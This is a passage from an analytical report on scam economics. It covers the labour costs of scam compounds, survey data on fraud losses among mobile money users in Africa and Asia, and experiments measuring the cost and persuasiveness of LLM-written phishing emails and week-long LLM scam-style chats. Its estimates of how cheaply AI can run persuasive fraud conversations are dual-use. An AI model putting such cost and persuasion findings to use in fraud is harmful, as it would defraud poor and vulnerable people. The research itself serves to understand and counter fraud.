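Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to 34 of the interviews, held from late 2024 into 2025. All 34 insiders said that workers used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish their English, translate, and draft replies from the chat history, copying text back and forth by hand. Fewer than 35% described trials in which one worker used an LLM to answer several victims at once, and none reported software that ran the whole trust-building stage. The insiders said the main obstacle to further automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than an API, the paid connection through which a company's software sends text to an LLM and gets replies.

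The claim came without figures, but the costs above suggest why it made sense to the people who made it. A manager with a full building has already bought the workers and signed the lease. Their pay depends mostly on what they bring in, so one more conversation costs him almost nothing. An API bill is new spending, and it covers conversations with people who never send money too. Workers with ordinary ChatGPT accounts were already getting translation and fluent English without the API.

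Someone setting up a new scam operation has to buy workers, rent space and hire supervisors before sending the first message, and each person drawn into conversation will cost something like $25 to $40. An LLM that is too expensive for a compound already full of workers may therefore save a new operation money.

Police raids push existing compounds towards the newcomer's position, because a manager who has lost his workers has to buy more. Gressel and colleagues expect pressure on the compounds to make forced labour less viable, and LLMs don't have to be housed in a building that police can raid. But raids may put less pressure on compounds than they appear to. The owners of Akshit's compound got a tip before the raid and moved the workers to a hotel. Hansen's sources say that many of the people released were low-level workers and that some compounds are filling up again. He expects no shortage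 of people desperate enough to take the jobs.

The insiders' comparison is also no evidence that poor people were safe from being targeted. In the earlier example of a compound with unpaid workers, an LLM cost more than a worker but still made poorer people worth talking to.

LLMs can also lower the cost of labour without replacing anyone. If the simultaneous chats being trialled let each worker draw in three times as many people, the cost per person would fall from $25–40 to $8–13, plus the cost of the LLM. Compounds would then be using AI alongside trafficked workers, so it would matter little which is cheaper. A compound might use the extra capacity to talk to poorer people, or use the translation to find more rich ones.

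The insiders' answer reflects prices in 2024 and early 2025, which Gressel and colleagues note were falling. Automation was also advancing. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Ling Li, a co-author of both the interview study and *Scam Factories*, as saying that AI already wrote and sent the first messages in some centres and might eventually take over the later steps.

Anyone redoing the comparison needs the current price of a whole AI conversation, including the ones that fail, and the rate at which AI conversations end in payment, which may differ from a worker's. The result also depends on whether the operator already has the worker. A worker already at a desk can hold another conversation for almost nothing, so a $10 AI conversation would cost more. It would cost far less than using a worker whom the operator still has to buy, house and guard.

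## Measuring what poor people already lose to fraud

The compounds' costs help to explain why fraudsters running long frauds passed over people who could lose only a few hundred dollars. Short frauds can be profitable at much smaller sums. In Kenya, the typical fraud victim in a 2025 survey of people who use mobile money and similar services had lost $19, which would pay for about four hours of a compound worker's time. Yet in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, 69% of such users said a fraudster had tried to deceive them in the past 12 months. Fraudsters with cheap phones already found many poor people worth defrauding, so an estimate of what AI changes has to start from what poor people were losing without it.

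### Who gets a request for money, and who pays

The widest survey is the World Bank's Global Findex, which covers how adults in about 140 countries use phones, accounts and payments. In 2024 its interviewers asked phone owners whether, in the past 12 months, they had received a "phone call or SMS or text message" from "someone you didn't know asking you to send money". *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19% of phone owners in low- and middle-income countries said yes, or 14% of all adults there. The figure was about 30% of phone owners in both sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America and the Caribbean.

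Interviewers then asked those people, "Did you send the money to this person?" CGAP's *Findex 2025* found that 2% of phone owners in sub-Saharan Africa and about 1% in Latin America and the Caribbean had lost money. So roughly one in 15 phone owners who got a request paid in sub-Saharan Africa, and one in 30 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

The raw answers are similar. Of 64,663 phone owners, 14,359 had received a request for money (World Bank, 2025), and 1,232 of those, or 8.6%, sent it, according to IHSN (2026), a catalogue of household surveys. The counts are not weighted by population. Gambia had about as many interviews as Uganda, which has many times more people, so the 8.6% describes the people interviewed better than it describes the world.

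The rate also varies widely between countries. In Gambia, 8 of the 138 people who got a request paid, according to IHSN, compared with none of 147 in Honduras. The rate is much higher in Ghana. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, cites the Findex report as showing that about 8% of phone users had received a scam call or text and sent money, 32% had received one and sent nothing, and 48% had received none. These shares add up to only 88%, so they are approximate. On these figures, one in five Ghanaians who got a request paid at least once in the year. Klapper and colleagues name Gabon and Senegal as other countries where requests are common and people often pay, so fraudsters in all three countries were evidently persuasive enough already.

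The question is narrow, and most of its gaps make the result too low. It leaves out callers who ask for a PIN instead of money, fake relatives whose number the victim recognises, fraudulent apps, and scams that begin on social media. It probably also misses nearly all romance-baiting and task scams. Counting honest requests for help from strangers pushes the result up, but the 2% is still best read as a minimum for sub-Saharan Africa.

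The 8.6% figure is too low to use as the conversion rate q in the profit formula, because it counts people who deleted a text without replying as having received a request. It is also too high to use as the yield of a single message, because one person may get dozens of messages in a year and pay once, and because people forget messages they ignored.

### What a typical victim loses

Findex didn't measure how much people lost. The best figures come from Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation that surveys people who have used mobile money, mobile banking or a cash agent in the past 12 months. In each country, its interviewers stop people at markets until they have about 1,000 interviews, half in the two largest cities and half in two rural areas.

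*Kenya 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) found that 70% of users had faced a fraud attempt in the past year and 14% had lost money, with a median loss of $19. The same team's *Uganda 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* found that 61% had faced an attempt and 9% had lost money, with a median loss of $22. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Tanzania 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026) found a median loss of $24, and its companion surveys found medians of $17 in Bangladesh (2026) and $29 in the Philippines (2026).

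These medians are close together, although the share of users who said they had met an attempt ranges from 18% in the Philippines to 86% in Tanzania. The share who lost money ranges only from 6% to 14%. Memory may explain part of the difference. A Tanzanian who gets an obvious scam text every week will report an attempt, while a Filipino who gets very few may remember only the one that worked. Whatever the reason, the estimate has to be based on the number of victims, which is hard to infer from the number of attempts.

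IPA's surveys also differ from Findex on attempted fraud, with a higher rate in Uganda and a lower one in the Philippines. In Uganda, 410 of the 850 phone owners in the Findex data (48%) had received a request for money, compared with 61% in IPA's survey. In the Philippines, the Findex count is 253 of 798 (32%), compared with IPA's 18%. IPA's question covers attempts to obtain personal financial information as well as money, so its figure should be higher in both countries. Differences between the samples must also matter, and the gaps in both countries are too large to treat either survey as exact.

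Blackmon and colleagues acknowledge that IPA's samples are not representative of all users. Half of the Kenyan respondents live in cities, compared with 25% of digital finance users nationally. In Uganda, the figures are 50% and 19%. CGAP's *Fraud in Digital Finance* calls the Ugandan survey national, which overstates how representative it is. City dwellers in both countries were more likely to say they had lost money, so the victim rates are probably somewhat higher than among all users. The loss sizes seem more reliable, since they were similar across five samples from very different countries.

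Most of the frauds behind these losses are simple. In Kenya and Uganda they usually arrive by phone call or text message. The most common is a request to reverse a payment that the fraudster claims to have sent by mistake. Kenyan fraudsters also often claim that the customer's account has a problem, and Ugandan fraudsters often offer free money. About 40% of Kenyans who spotted the last attempt noticed an unfamiliar transaction, or a call from an ordinary number instead of the company's. None of these frauds requires a fluent, month-long conversation. Fake apps also cost 6% of Kenyan respondents and 3% of Ugandan respondents money in the past year.

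### The median and the mean answer different questions

The median victim lost $19, but a scammer's income depends on the mean loss, which is much higher because a few people lose a lot. Blackmon and colleagues report a mean loss of $9.08 across the whole Kenyan sample, including people who lost nothing. Since 14% lost money, the mean loss per victim was about $65, more than three times the median. In Uganda, the mean loss of $5.54 across the whole sample works out to about $62 per victim.

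The profit formula should therefore use about $60 to test whether phone fraud against mobile money users is profitable overall, and about $20 to test whether defrauding the typical victim is profitable. A caller who can't tell in advance who has money will call everyone, and the occasional large theft makes up for the small ones. Poor people can thus become victims of a fraud that wouldn't be profitable if it reached only them.

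The means are much less reliable than the medians. They come from about 140 victims in Kenya and 90 in Uganda, so one very large loss could shift either mean by several dollars. Blackmon and colleagues multiply the means by the number of digital finance users in each country to estimate annual losses of roughly $280 million in Kenya and $106 million in Uganda. Those totals are probably too high because the samples are so urban.

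The amount a poor person can lose is also limited, but the limit is higher than their wallet balance. In the Kenyan survey, 81% of respondents said it would be difficult to find $100 within a month in an emergency, and half of Ugandan respondents said the same of $52. A fraud that asks such people for several hundred dollars will mostly fail, however convincing the conversation. But mobile credit lets victims pay with borrowed money. Some 57% of the Ugandan respondents had taken a mobile loan, and about 40% of the Kenyans used overdrafts. A fraudster who controls an account can also borrow on it directly. Nsengiyumva's *A software security review on Uganda's Mobile Money Services* (2025) describes a phone thief who emptied the owner's wallet and then took out a loan in the owner's name.

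### Why a $22 theft could pay without AI

The Ugandan figures allow a rough check on whether thefts this small are worth a thief's time. Blackmon and colleagues report that the $22 median loss is 23% of the median monthly household income in the areas surveyed. That puts the median income at about $96 a month, or 55 cents an hour for a 40-hour week. One successful theft of $22 therefore brings in about as much as a typical household there earns in a week.

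Users who receive fraud attempts typically get about one a month. Of every 100 users, 61 receive a total of about 730 attempts a year, and 9 lose money, which is one victim for every 81 attempts. Suppose each attempt takes the fraudster ten minutes, which is more than a text message or an unanswered call needs. In a 40-hour week, the fraudster could make 240 attempts, find three victims and take $66, about three times the median household's weekly income.

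Two obvious corrections make the calling less attractive to a fraudster. People forget attempts, so the true number might be twice as high, and up to a third of the victims may have lost their money to fake apps rather than calls. With both corrections, a week of calling produces one victim, and the fraudster earns about what the median household does. The calculation leaves out airtime and the cost of getting the cash out, which a later section counts. But it also uses the median loss, and the mean is nearly three times as large.

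So phone fraud on poor people looks like a viable living for someone whose alternative is an ordinary local income, and it needs no computing. For a compound with costs of $5 an hour, the same week's work would cost $200 and bring in $66 at best. This difference in costs is probably the main reason poor people suffered a lot of fraud even though the compounds didn't target them.

The calculation uses figures from 2025, when some Ugandan fraudsters may already have had help from AI. But fraud was already common before then. In 2021, 49% of Ugandan users had encountered a fraud attempt in the previous year. Business Insider Bangladesh's *10% of MFS users fall victim to fraud* reports a survey of 9,279 adults in Bangladesh from the same year, in which one in ten users of mobile financial services had faced fraud. The rates were almost equal for men and women, and for urban and rural users.

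High exposure doesn't prove that the callers were making money. Some could be beginners who give up after a month of failure and are replaced by others, much as Herley's critics suggested about the Nigerian emails. The Ugandan figures make this less likely to explain the whole business, since respondents lost enough money to support someone.

### Whether poorer people lose more often

Whether fraud falls more heavily on poorer people within a country and whether it falls more heavily on people in poorer countries are separate questions, with separate evidence.

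Within countries, there is little sign that scammers skipped the poor. Blackmon and colleagues estimated each respondent's probability of being poor from household characteristics and split the sample at the median. In Kenya, the poorer half encountered fraud attempts about as often as the other half. In Uganda, the less poor half reported more attempts. Education made no significant difference to attempts in Kenya, but better-educated Ugandans reported more attempts and were also more likely to have lost money. Neither survey reports a difference in money lost by poverty.

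These comparisons are coarse. The "less poor" half of the people in a Ugandan market are not rich, and the sample leaves out people who don't use digital finance, who tend to be the poorest. Better-educated people may also report more attempts because they recognise more of them as fraud. Still, the Kenyan result is what one would expect if callers dial sequential numbers without knowing whom they are calling.

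Findex data could settle the point for many more countries. Klapper and colleagues compare the poorest 40% of adults with the richest 60% on phone ownership, saving and borrowing, but they break down scams only by country and by sex (women are no more likely than men to receive requests or to pay). The individual answers are public, so an analyst could split the two scam questions by household income and directly measure the r and q that phone fraudsters achieve with poor people. In most countries only a handful of respondents paid, so the analysis would have to pool whole regions.

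The link with income is stronger between countries. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (Houtti, Roy and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,369 people in 12 countries, from Egypt and Indonesia to Sweden and the United Kingdom. A polling firm recruited them through online panels and weighted the answers to match each country's population by age, sex and, in most cases, education and region. On average, 15% of a country's respondents said they had lost money to a scam in the past year. The rate was 25% in South Africa and 7% in South Korea. It tended to be lower in countries with higher national income, with a rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would mean that ranking the countries by income exactly reversed their ranking by loss rate).

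Fake jobs and investments also made up a larger share of fraud in poorer countries, with a correlation of −0.90. Scammers more often made first contact through social media and messaging apps in poorer countries, and by email in richer ones. Houtti and colleagues link South Africa's many job scams to its 32.1% unemployment rate.

This survey can't show that poor people lose more often than rich people. The correlation between 12 national averages would look the same if the victims in South Africa were mainly its better-off citizens. Everyone in the sample was online, but many of the poorest adults in poorer countries aren't. In low- and middle-income countries, 67% of adults use the internet, according to Klapper and colleagues. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a scam, and the most common types included online shopping that went wrong, which is very different from a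 caller asking for a mobile money transfer. This helps explain why the same kind of question can produce 15% here and 2% for sub-Saharan Africa in Findex.

Industry surveys give even higher numbers. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* reports that 23% of adults worldwide lost money to scams. The Express Tribune, citing a survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets, reports an average loss of $139 per victim in Pakistan and a national total of about $9.3 billion. Dividing the total by the average loss gives 67 million victims, nearly half of Pakistan's adults. Either the victim rate or the average loss must be too high for the country as a whole, most likely because respondents were richer and more often online than people who didn't answer.

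### Poor people in rich countries

The evidence is thinner for poor people in rich countries. Houtti and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that found almost 16% of American consumers had been victims of fraud within a year. That is higher than IPA's rate for any of its five countries, though the definitions differ. Two tendencies may well cancel out in a national rate. People with more money shop more, hold more accounts and have more to steal, while people looking for work or credit meet more fake job and loan offers.

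In the United Kingdom, a victim can lose much less than the scammer gains, because banks have to reimburse many customers who are tricked into sending a payment. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP fraud survey 2025* found that about two in five victims got all their money back and more than a third got nothing. Around half of those who got nothing hadn't asked, mostly because they didn't know they could. If poorer customers know less about their rights, they will bear more of the final loss even where the scammer steals the same amount from everyone. In the profit formula, L should be the sum stolen, before any refund from the bank.

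American case reports, such as those of the fake kidnapping and the fake bail call, suggest losses much larger than $20. But reporters choose such cases because they are striking, so they don't show what low-income Americans lose on average.

### Why complaints undercount poorer victims

Surveys are expensive, so regulators mostly count complaints instead. The FTC has estimated that only 10–12% of scams are reported to it, according to Houtti and colleagues. Complaints would still show how fraud is distributed if all victims were equally likely to complain. But suppose that one rich victim in eight complains and one poor victim in sixteen. Equal numbers of victims would then produce twice as many complaints from the rich, and a regulator would conclude that scammers target the rich more.

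Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, measured this bias in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020). When the agency takes a fraudulent company to court, it can obtain the company's customer records, which show where the victims live whether or not they complained. Raval compared these records with complaints about the same companies and found fewer complaints per victim in communities with many Black or Hispanic residents than in other communities. These communities tend to be poorer, so complaint data will probably understate fraud in poor neighbourhoods too.

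Fraud also goes underreported in poorer countries. On average, 37% of scam victims in the 12-country survey told nobody in a position to act, and people in poorer countries more often said they wanted to report the scam but didn't know how (a correlation of −0.82). Among IPA's respondents, 22% in Uganda and 32% in Kenya formally reported the last fraud attempt they encountered. The Daily Observer, a Bangladeshi newspaper, cites a survey in which only 7.6% of defrauded mobile money customers had gone to the police.

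Someone who has lost $22 has good reason not to complain. Among the Ugandans who sought redress for any kind of problem with digital finance, nearly a fifth spent money on things like airtime and travel to do so, $4.32 on average. Of those who had lost money, only 20% recovered any of it. A 20% chance of getting back $22 is worth $4.40, so someone who has to pay to complain can expect to gain about 8 cents. Providers don't seem hopeful either. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Policy Model on Consumer Protection for Digital Financial Services in Africa* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the mobile money providers in one sample thought law enforcement was ineffective against fraud.

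Complaints also overstate typical losses, because people are more likely to complain about large ones. Nsengiyumva collected posts from a 2025 Twitter campaign against theft from Ugandan mobile money accounts and found about 125 that named a sum. These totaled $412,068, or about $3,300 each, 150 times IPA's median. Many of the posts concerned stolen phones or failed transfers, and the software that extracted the sums made mistakes, but these errors can't explain the whole gap. A regulator who relied on such posts would mistake mobile money fraud for a middle-class problem.

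It is also unclear what the official counts measure. Daily News' *Tanzania records 10pc decline in mobile money fraud* reports that the communications regulator recorded 13,837 cases in June and 12,475 in September. About 860 of the roughly 1,000 people IPA interviewed in Tanzania had met an attempt in the past year, so the national figure must be a tiny part of the total. Two regions, Rukwa and Morogoro, had 8,638 of the cases, while Dar es Salaam, the largest city, had 1,152, according to Daily News' *Mobile money scam attempts decline as 'Sitapeliki' campaign bears fruit*. The newspaper takes this as a sign that fraudsters increasingly target rural people. But if the regulator records where the fraudulent numbers operate, the figures would show where the callers live, and such an extreme cluster in two regions fits that reading at least as well.

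Surveys also miss some victims. Houtti and colleagues cite studies in which only about half of known fraud victims admitted it when asked. If that holds for mobile money users, the true victim rates could be up to twice those in the surveys. But shame may affect people who lose $20 differently from people who lose a pension, and nobody seems to have tested this for small losses.

### Figures to use in the estimate

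A figure in the table counts as strong if it comes from a face-to-face survey that asked people about their own experience and either drew its sample from the whole population or agreed closely with similar surveys elsewhere. All other figures count as weak. The Findex rates are strong only as minimums, because the question leaves out many kinds of fraud. "Digital finance users" are the people in the IPA and CGAP surveys, who are more active customers than the average phone owner.

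| Group | Loss per victim (L) | Share losing money in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Phone owners, sub-Saharan Africa | not asked | 2%, strong as a minimum |
| Phone owners, Latin America and the Caribbean | not asked | about 1%, strong as a minimum |
| Phone owners, Ghana | not asked | about 8%, weak |
| Digital finance users, Kenya | $19 median, strong; about $65 mean, weak | 14%, weak |
| Digital finance users, Uganda | $22 median, strong; about $62 mean, weak | 9%, weak |
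| Digital finance users, Tanzania | $24 median, strong | 6%, weak |
| Digital finance users, Bangladesh | $17 median, strong | 6%, weak |
| Digital finance users, Philippines | $29 median, strong | 8%, weak |
| Digital finance users, Senegal | no figure | 8%, weak |
| Digital finance users, Côte d'Ivoire | no figure | 5%, weak |
| Internet users, average of 12 countries | not asked | 15%, weak for poor people |
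| Fraud victims, Pakistan | $139 mean, weak | no usable figure |
| Consumers of all incomes, United States | no figure by income | almost 16% in 2017, weak for poor people |

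## Measuring what an AI conversation costs and how well it persuades

A fraudster who takes $20 from a typical mobile money customer can't afford to spend much on the people who never pay. In the profit formula, that spending depends on the conversation cost, c, and the conversion rate, q. Payrolls, quotas and surveys give rough values for human callers and chat workers, but the values for AI have to come from experiments. These give a fairly reliable estimate of c for short chats but a much less reliable estimate of q, because researchers could only test simulated victims or people who had no money at stake.

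### What a short chat costs

The best cost figures come from *I Do Intend to Deliver*, an experiment from November 2026. Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure had ten models play a seller who gives away patio furniture but wants $70 for delivery in advance, or $35 in advance and $35 on arrival. The same model also played the buyer. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four kinds of buyer, from credulous to guarded, for a total of 1,200. The buyer sent money in 737 of them, or 61%, usually by the third turn. (Some models refused to play or warned the buyer, which matters for safeguards.)

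Both sides of all 1,200 conversations together cost at most $18.12, or 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. The cost per conversation is a good estimate for a short text chat at late-2026 prices. The cost per payment is a poor estimate of the cost per victim, because Squire's instructions told every simulated buyer that they wanted the furniture and would pay for delivery. The instructions also told them that they were in a simulation. The buyers differed only in how much reassurance they needed. When the seller played along, three of the four kinds of buyer paid about 90% of the time. The guarded buyers, who wanted proof that they could find the seller again, paid 21% of the time. Squire warns against comparing these rates with those of real people.

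Many people who answer a listing or a text message are only curious, and some have already recognised the scam. Suppose 1% of them pay, close to the one victim per 81 attempts in the Ugandan survey. Each payment then has to cover the cost of 100 conversations.

| Model | Cost per conversation | Cost per payment in the simulation | Cost per payment if 1% pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest of the ten | under 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | 8 cents |
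| Average | 1.5 cents | 2.5 cents | $1.51 |
| Most expensive per conversation | 4.1 cents | 5.4 cents | $4.05 |

If 1% of people pay, each payment costs an average of $1.51, which is 60 times the published figure. This estimate includes the buyer's half of the conversation, which a scammer wouldn't pay for, so it is too high in that respect. It could also be too low, because the simulated chats were short and real people who never pay might talk for much longer. Squire cut conversations off at 12 turns. A model rereads the whole chat before each reply, so a 12-turn conversation takes about four times as much writing as a three-turn one and about 13 times as much reading. If every non-payer talked for 12 turns, a payment would cost between about $6 and $20.

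How much AI saves a scammer depends on whose labour it replaces. A ten-minute call costs a compound about 85 cents, so if one call in a hundred succeeds, the compound spends $85 on labour per payment, several times what a typical mobile money victim loses. A Ugandan caller whose time is worth 55 cents an hour spends about $9 on the same hundred calls. At $1.51 per payment, AI saves the compound more than $80 per victim and the local caller less than $8. AI therefore does far more to make $20 thefts profitable for compounds than to help the people who already commit them.

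### Longer frauds and falling prices

The cost of a romance-baiting conversation has to be extrapolated from the short chats in Squire's experiment, where the average model cost about half a cent per turn. An AI that sent 50 messages a day for two months would send 3,000 replies, which would cost about $15 with the average model, under $1 with the cheapest and about $40 with the most expensive. Because these figures include the buyer's half of the chat, they leave some room for the cost of the longer instructions and the memory of past days that a long relationship needs, though perhaps not enough.

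A compound pays roughly $25 to $40 for each person its workers draw in, so AI is usually but not always cheaper at late-2026 prices. AI cost much more in late 2024, when Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about it and were told that trafficked labour was cheaper.

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. By September 2026, token prices had fallen so far that an article in Fortune, Roytburg (2026), *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, described the drop as a threat to the investment boom. The same month, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a conversation that cost $40 when the insiders first answered the question would cost about 24 cents two years later.

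The rate depends heavily on the task, however. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another group's finding that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. At the slowest of these rates, the $40 conversation would still cost about $4 after two years. The cost of solving mathematics problems may also be a poor guide to the cost of convincingly posing as a friend. And scammers might spend part of the savings on better models, so their bills would fall more slowly than the price of a given level of ability.

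Scammers can also run a model themselves and pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. If that gap holds, scammers will soon be able to run a model as persuasive as today's best on a home computer, and no AI company will be able to cut off their access.

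For short chats, further price cuts hardly matter. If the average conversation became 13 times cheaper, the computing cost per victim at a 1% conversion rate would fall from $1.51 to 12 cents, saving the scammer $1.39 on a $20 theft. A higher conversion rate helps the scammer more because it spreads the cost of both reaching people and talking to them over more victims.

### What a click measures

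Most experiments on AI persuasion use phishing emails and count how many recipients click on a link. Someone who clicks has responded but hasn't lost anything yet, so click rates are closest to the reply rate, r, in the formula. The value of q depends on what people do after clicking, and none of the trials below followed anyone as far as a payment.

The cost of writing a tailored email belongs in the reach cost, a, because the scammer pays it for every recipient. Estimates range from a fraction of a cent to four cents. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, May 2026) gives the lowest, $0.002 to $0.004 per email. In that study, five models wrote nearly 18,000 emails drawing on people's public Instagram posts. The estimate doesn't match the study's own data, though. For GPT-4, it reports an average of 553 tokens read and 208 written, at prices of $10 and $30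 per million, which comes to about 1.2 cents, or about three times the top of the stated range. The models were also old, so a scammer in late 2026 could probably get the same quality for less. Any of these costs is small compared with a $20 theft, but the scammer pays it hundreds of times for each victim.

### The first test and its arithmetic

The four-cent figure comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the spear-phishing study behind the 54% click rate. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. Each person received an ordinary phishing email, an email written by human experts, a fully automated AI email, or an AI email that a person had checked. The expert and fully automated emails each had a 54% click rate,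 and the checked AI emails had a 56% click rate.

With about 25 people in each group, the 54% could easily have been 30% or 78%. The participants had also told the researchers which university they belonged to and what they worked on, which helped the AI. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group. The result therefore shows that AI could match one good email aimed at students and researchers, but not that it could match an expert who studies each target.

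The study's break-even model assumes that each success brings in $136 and that building the system costs $16,120. Each email costs five cents for computing and sending, plus a minute of labor at Russian wages. To estimate the share of clicks that turn into money, Heiding and colleagues used the conversion rates of lawful online businesses, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%. The campaign breaks even at 2,859 emails with the highest rate, 10,213 with the median, and 54,123 with the lowest.

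Having a person check the AI's emails raised the click rate by two percentage points but took several minutes per email. In the model, checking cut the profit per hour of work from about $95 to $37 at the median conversion rate. A scammer with a limited number of workers would earn more by leaving the AI's emails unchecked and sending more of them.

### Larger trials

The break-even figures depend heavily on the 54% click rate, and a much larger trial found a lower one. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails during security training for the 7,741 employees of a German university. For the 3,310 people in the main group, small open models searched the web for each person and wrote the emails for less than three cents each, and 10.0% of recipients clicked. Generic emails got clicks from 3.7% of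 recipients when an AI wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. A phishing researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails got the highest click rate, 24.2%.

Replacing 54% with 10% in the earlier profit model raises the break-even point to about 17,000 emails at the highest conversion rate and 90,000 at the median. At the lowest conversion rate, every email loses money. A large criminal operation could still send that many emails, but it would need a list of that many people worth writing to.

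The 10% rate is probably lower than it would otherwise have been, because the university had warned its staff a week before the emails began and they had been through similar training before. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a minimum for this reason, and because stronger commercial models wrote better profiles in a small side test. The university's spam filter let every message through by arrangement, which may have raised the rate, since a scammer loses some messages to filters. But when the researchers tested the filter separately, it caught only one of 3,949 emails.

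Among people with public information online, tailoring emails raised the click rate by a factor of between 1.5 and 2. Czybik and colleagues say it almost tripled the rate, but the AI could tailor emails only to people with some information online, while most of the people who got generic emails had none. The lower estimate compares tailored emails with generic ones sent to 600 people who had public information. About 5% of them clicked on the human-written version and 7% on the AI-written one.

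Tailoring emails may not be worth the cost to scammers going after small sums. It costs about $3 per hundred emails and brings in roughly four extra clicks, or about 72 cents per extra click. If 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, the victim has to lose more than about $31 for the tailoring to pay for itself, even if the scammer has no launderers to pay. Kenyan victims lose $19 at the median and about $65 on average. Tailoring would pay only if occasional large thefts made up for the typical small ones, and a generic message would often do nearly as well.

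Tailoring also requires information about the target. The researchers found no public information about 3,731 of the university's employees, almost half. Poorer people without a staff page or professional profile are presumably even harder to research on the open web, though social media may fill the gap. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that 10 to 15 Instagram posts supplied most of the useful detail about a person. More detail didn't always help. In the German trial, the people with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a tailored email.

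In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge AI-written phishing emails that contained increasing amounts of detail about their own jobs. The odds that someone said they would click rose by 28% with each of the three steps from the least to the most personal email, roughly doubling overall. But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the request came through an unusual channel. Participants had supplied the details themselves, so the AI had far better information than a scammer usually would. They also knew that the emails were fake, and they may act differently in a busy inbox than they said they would in a survey.

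Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also had 70 people in the United States rate how suspicious emails looked, from 1 to 5. The AI-written phishing emails averaged 2.75, against 4.44 for real phishing emails. The people who rated the AI's emails found ordinary office emails more suspicious, at 3.11. However, the real phishing emails came from a database of reported attacks, so the comparison left out more convincing attacks that nobody reported.

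Larger trials haven't settled whether AI writes better phishing emails than people do. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two among about 9,000 employees of a large public university, using emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. According to Czybik and colleagues, the AI's emails could match those written by people. They also describe a trial with 36,699 recipients in which AI-written emails got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. The same technique can evidently get a click rate of 4% in one workplace and 30% in another, so no single rate from these trials can be applied to a different population.

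### A week of conversation

Alongside their interviews with compound insiders, Gressel and colleagues ran the trial closest to a real scam conversation. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with a person and with an LLM posing as one, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Both followed a daily plan that drew on scammers' playbooks but kept to friendship instead of romance. On the last day, both asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The LLM persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partner 18%.

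The volunteers also trusted the AI more (p < 0.01) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one called the conversations "almost addictive". An LLM can give every person that kind of attention, while a compound worker has to divide it among dozens of conversations.

Only 22 volunteers finished the study, with about ten installations for the AI and four for the human. Each volunteer got both requests, so the evidence for a difference comes only from those who agreed to one and not the other. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if nobody complied with both. Another ten people left the study, some because they lost interest. A scammer would also fail to convert people who lose interest, and counting all ten as refusals lowers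 the rates to about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

The comparison also favoured the AI in other ways. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scam workers have months of practice and are often desperate, so they would probably do better. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which may have appealed more to a group made up mostly of graduates.

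An app install is closer to a payment than a click is, because it comes at the end of a relationship and in response to a request. But it costs the volunteer nothing, and both rates are far above anything plausible for a real scam. Even the human partners succeeded 18% of the time, more than three times the 5% or so that compound quotas imply. The rates themselves therefore can't be used as estimates of q. The ratio between them might carry over better to real scams, since most of what makes volunteers unusually cooperative applies to both the human and AI partners.

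The AI was about 2.5 times as persuasive as the human in the week-long chats, equally persuasive in the 2024 email test, and 0.4 times as persuasive as the phishing researcher in the German trial. The German trial used the weakest models, which explains part of the difference. The type of task may explain more of it. Writing one clever email takes skill, while a week of friendly chat takes patience, and an LLM can keep chatting indefinitely. If the task does matter in this way, AI will have its greatest advantage in long frauds, the kind that compounds screened poor people out of.

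### Mobile money customers are a different audience

The people in these trials were mostly students, university employees and workers in rich countries. The volunteers in the week-long trial came from 12 countries, but most had a degree and all said they were proficient in English. It isn't obvious whether less educated people would be easier to persuade. In Uganda, better-educated users were more likely to have lost money, and Czybik and colleagues cite research that found no clear link between demographics and susceptibility to phishing.

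A more predictable difference is that a volunteer who trusts a partner can always install a free app, while a customer who trusts a caller may have no money to send. For any given request, the conversion rate will therefore be lower among people with lower incomes, even if everyone is equally persuaded. A scammer can recover some of the loss by asking for less.

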